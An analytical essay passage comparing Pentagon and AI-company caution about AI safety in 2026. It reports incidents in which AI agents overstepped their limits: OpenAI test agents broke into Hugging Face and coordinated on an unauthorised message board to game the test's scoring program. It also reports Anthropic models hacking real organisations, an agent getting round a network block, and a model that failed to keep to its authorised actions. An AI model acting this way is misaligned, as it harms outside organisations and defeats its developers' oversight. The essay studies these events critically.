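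Taken at face value, this is premise 6 in an official's own words, but Hegseth did not define "alignment", which can also mean getting every department to agree. The surrounding sentences are about measuring how quickly the Pentagon adopts new technology and don't mention models' goals. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he used nearly the same line and complained about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story on a local station's website, quotes the two remarks together. This context favours the office meaning, though the drafters of an AI strategy probably also knew the technical one.

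Elsewhere in the strategy, Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" that slow experiments and the introduction of new systems, in areas including data sharing, hiring, and testing and certification. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in a statute. Officials are to treat trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war", and new models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. The version of ChatGPT that the Pentagon added to GenAI.mil in August had needed months of security testing, so the 30-day target leaves much less time for checks. The strategy's "Responsible AI" section deals with removing ideological "tuning" and suppliers' restrictions, and contains no instruction to test models for dangerous behaviour.

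In Hegseth's defence, the strategy mainly gives soldiers models that companies have already tested and released to the public. Rushing to install such a model is less dangerous than rushing to train a new one, and keeping an old model may lead to mistakes that a newer one would not make. The strategy is therefore good evidence of the Pentagon's attitude to caution, but only indirect evidence of how it would behave if it built its own AI.

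### The older rules

The 2026 documents did not simply sweep away what came before. These were the main American rules by the end of the year:

| Rule | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI principles, 2020 | AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable | Not withdrawn, but all guidance must now fit the January strategy |
| Responsible AI tenets, 2021 | Oversight, verification and monitoring | Guidance only |
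| Directive 3000.09, 2012, revised 2023 | Extra review of some autonomous weapons | In force until the Pentagon replaces it, as Trump has ordered |
| January 2026 strategy | Faster adoption, "any lawful use" | In force |
| June 2026 order | Faster adoption, with AI that is reliable and controllable | In force |

The 2020 principle closest to the worry about losing control is "governable", which means that people should be able to detect unintended behaviour in a system and switch the system off. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ reports that most had taken at least first steps to follow the 2021 tenets, which grew out of the 2020 principles. But four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three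 did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the results suggest neglect of the tenets more than defiance.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The defence website War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not require a human to approve each attack, although politicians and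 officials often say it does.

It is hard to know how much the reviews have achieved. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions that the Pentagon did not properly answer. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

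Trump's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to mistaken attacks on American troops or allied civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily introduced weapon into such an attack so that the host country would expel American forces. Autonomous weapons can endanger commanders' own troops, which gives commanders a reason to be careful that they might not have with, say, a surveillance system.

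The June order also requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Agencies are to prioritise research on steerability, if Congress provides the money, and to draw up standard testing methods. In September the Pentagon's chief information officer issued rules requiring a person to approve any AI-written change to software that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

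Weapons policy, however, was moving toward more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised manual on choosing targets that the military approved in April without announcing it. The manual describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and a time when the speed of war may require complete autonomy. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. By December the Pentagon was planning a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress was uncertain.

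### Were the companies careful?

Among civilian developers, Anthropic is probably the best known for its concern about safety. It had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. On 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's demand, a new version of its safety policy took effect without that pledge. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish safety plans and risk reports.

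The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if less careful rivals carry on. This follows the race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But the promise then lapses when the race is close, which is when the public would most want it. Anthropic thus became less strict about how it would develop Claude's successors in the same week that it was stricter than the Pentagon about how others used Claude.

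The most serious accident of the summer happened in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This was a failure of alignment as well as security, because the agents were pursuing a better score in ways their developers had not intended.

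Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations. On 30 July the company disclosed that they had done so to three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September. Neither company intended these incidents, but both had given models capable of hacking access to systems outside the tests.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a program scores a model's attempts at tasks. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI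 paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this followed an incident in which an agent got round a network block during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the best evidence of civilian caution in 2026, because OpenAI gave up a product before it could harm customers. The training pauses are more mixed evidence, because they delayed the companies' work but came after the break-ins and responded to risks that both companies had been warning about for years.

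The Pentagon appears to have announced nothing comparable, though it was not training frontier models and had less to pause.

### How the public found out

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. Four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. It then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. Anthropic made its disclosure two weeks after Hugging Face did. The events it disclosed went back to April, so the publicity may have prompted Anthropic to look at its old tests, or at least to publish what it found. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came from journalists. By September a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies.

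If a classified project's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company would still have noticed and could still have told the public, but it would have been much less likely to learn who was responsible. Intelligence agencies routinely break into foreign networks and rarely admit it, so investigators might have assumed the attack was ordinary spying. An inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees might have learned the truth, but outside researchers would not have published a report six weeks later. The project would also have had no customers or investors to reassure.

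An agency might also have prevented the attack. Governments often keep classified networks physically separate from the internet, so AI agents on such a network would have had no easy route to Hugging Face. This isolation is an advantage of a secret project because it protects outsiders during testing. But it doesn't make the agents less willing to cheat, and the agency would face that problem again when it connected them to the systems they were meant to use.

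The public knows much less about the Pentagon's conduct, even where it is not classified. The targeting manual was unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it, and the public learned of the changes only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The GAO could question officials because Congress gives it that power. Some of the Pentagon's internal reasoning about Anthropic came out because the company took Hegseth to court, which a laboratory inside the Pentagon could not have done. Judge Lin relied partly on a department memo that gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level.

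The companies had more known failures than the Pentagon in 2026, but they also did more of the risky work and faced more people who could expose them, so simply comparing the number of accidents is misleading. A short list of failures from a classified programme would be reassuring only if outsiders could check it.

### The same pressure on both

The Pentagon's stated policy on safety looks worse than the companies'. Hegseth put speed ahead of caution more bluntly than any leading developer would in a public document. But his strategy reflects who was in charge as well as the kind of institution the Pentagon is. In 2023, when the armed forces had much the same mission and many of the same rivals, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said in a speech reported by Joint Base San Antonio that safety was critical because "unsafe systems are ineffective systems". A government building powerful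 AI could change its attitude to safety as quickly after an election, in either direction.

Hegseth and Anthropic also gave similar reasons for moving faster. Hegseth feared that adversaries would get ahead, and Anthropic made any pause depend on its lead over competitors. Military rivalry may be the stronger pressure, since a country can lose far more by losing a war than a company can by losing customers. But commercial rivalry affected the more dangerous work in 2026, because the companies were the ones building new frontier models.

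In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The companies were willing to accept evaluators on their own, but they wanted any agreement to slow down to bind their rivals too. At the end of the month Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

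The evidence from 2026 therefore does not support premise 6 as a general rule about agencies and companies. It gives more support to the narrower worry that a classified project would face less outside pressure to change course. OpenAI and Anthropic changed course after break-ins that outsiders could see, but a classified project under the same competitive pressure would rely largely on its own managers to decide when to stop.
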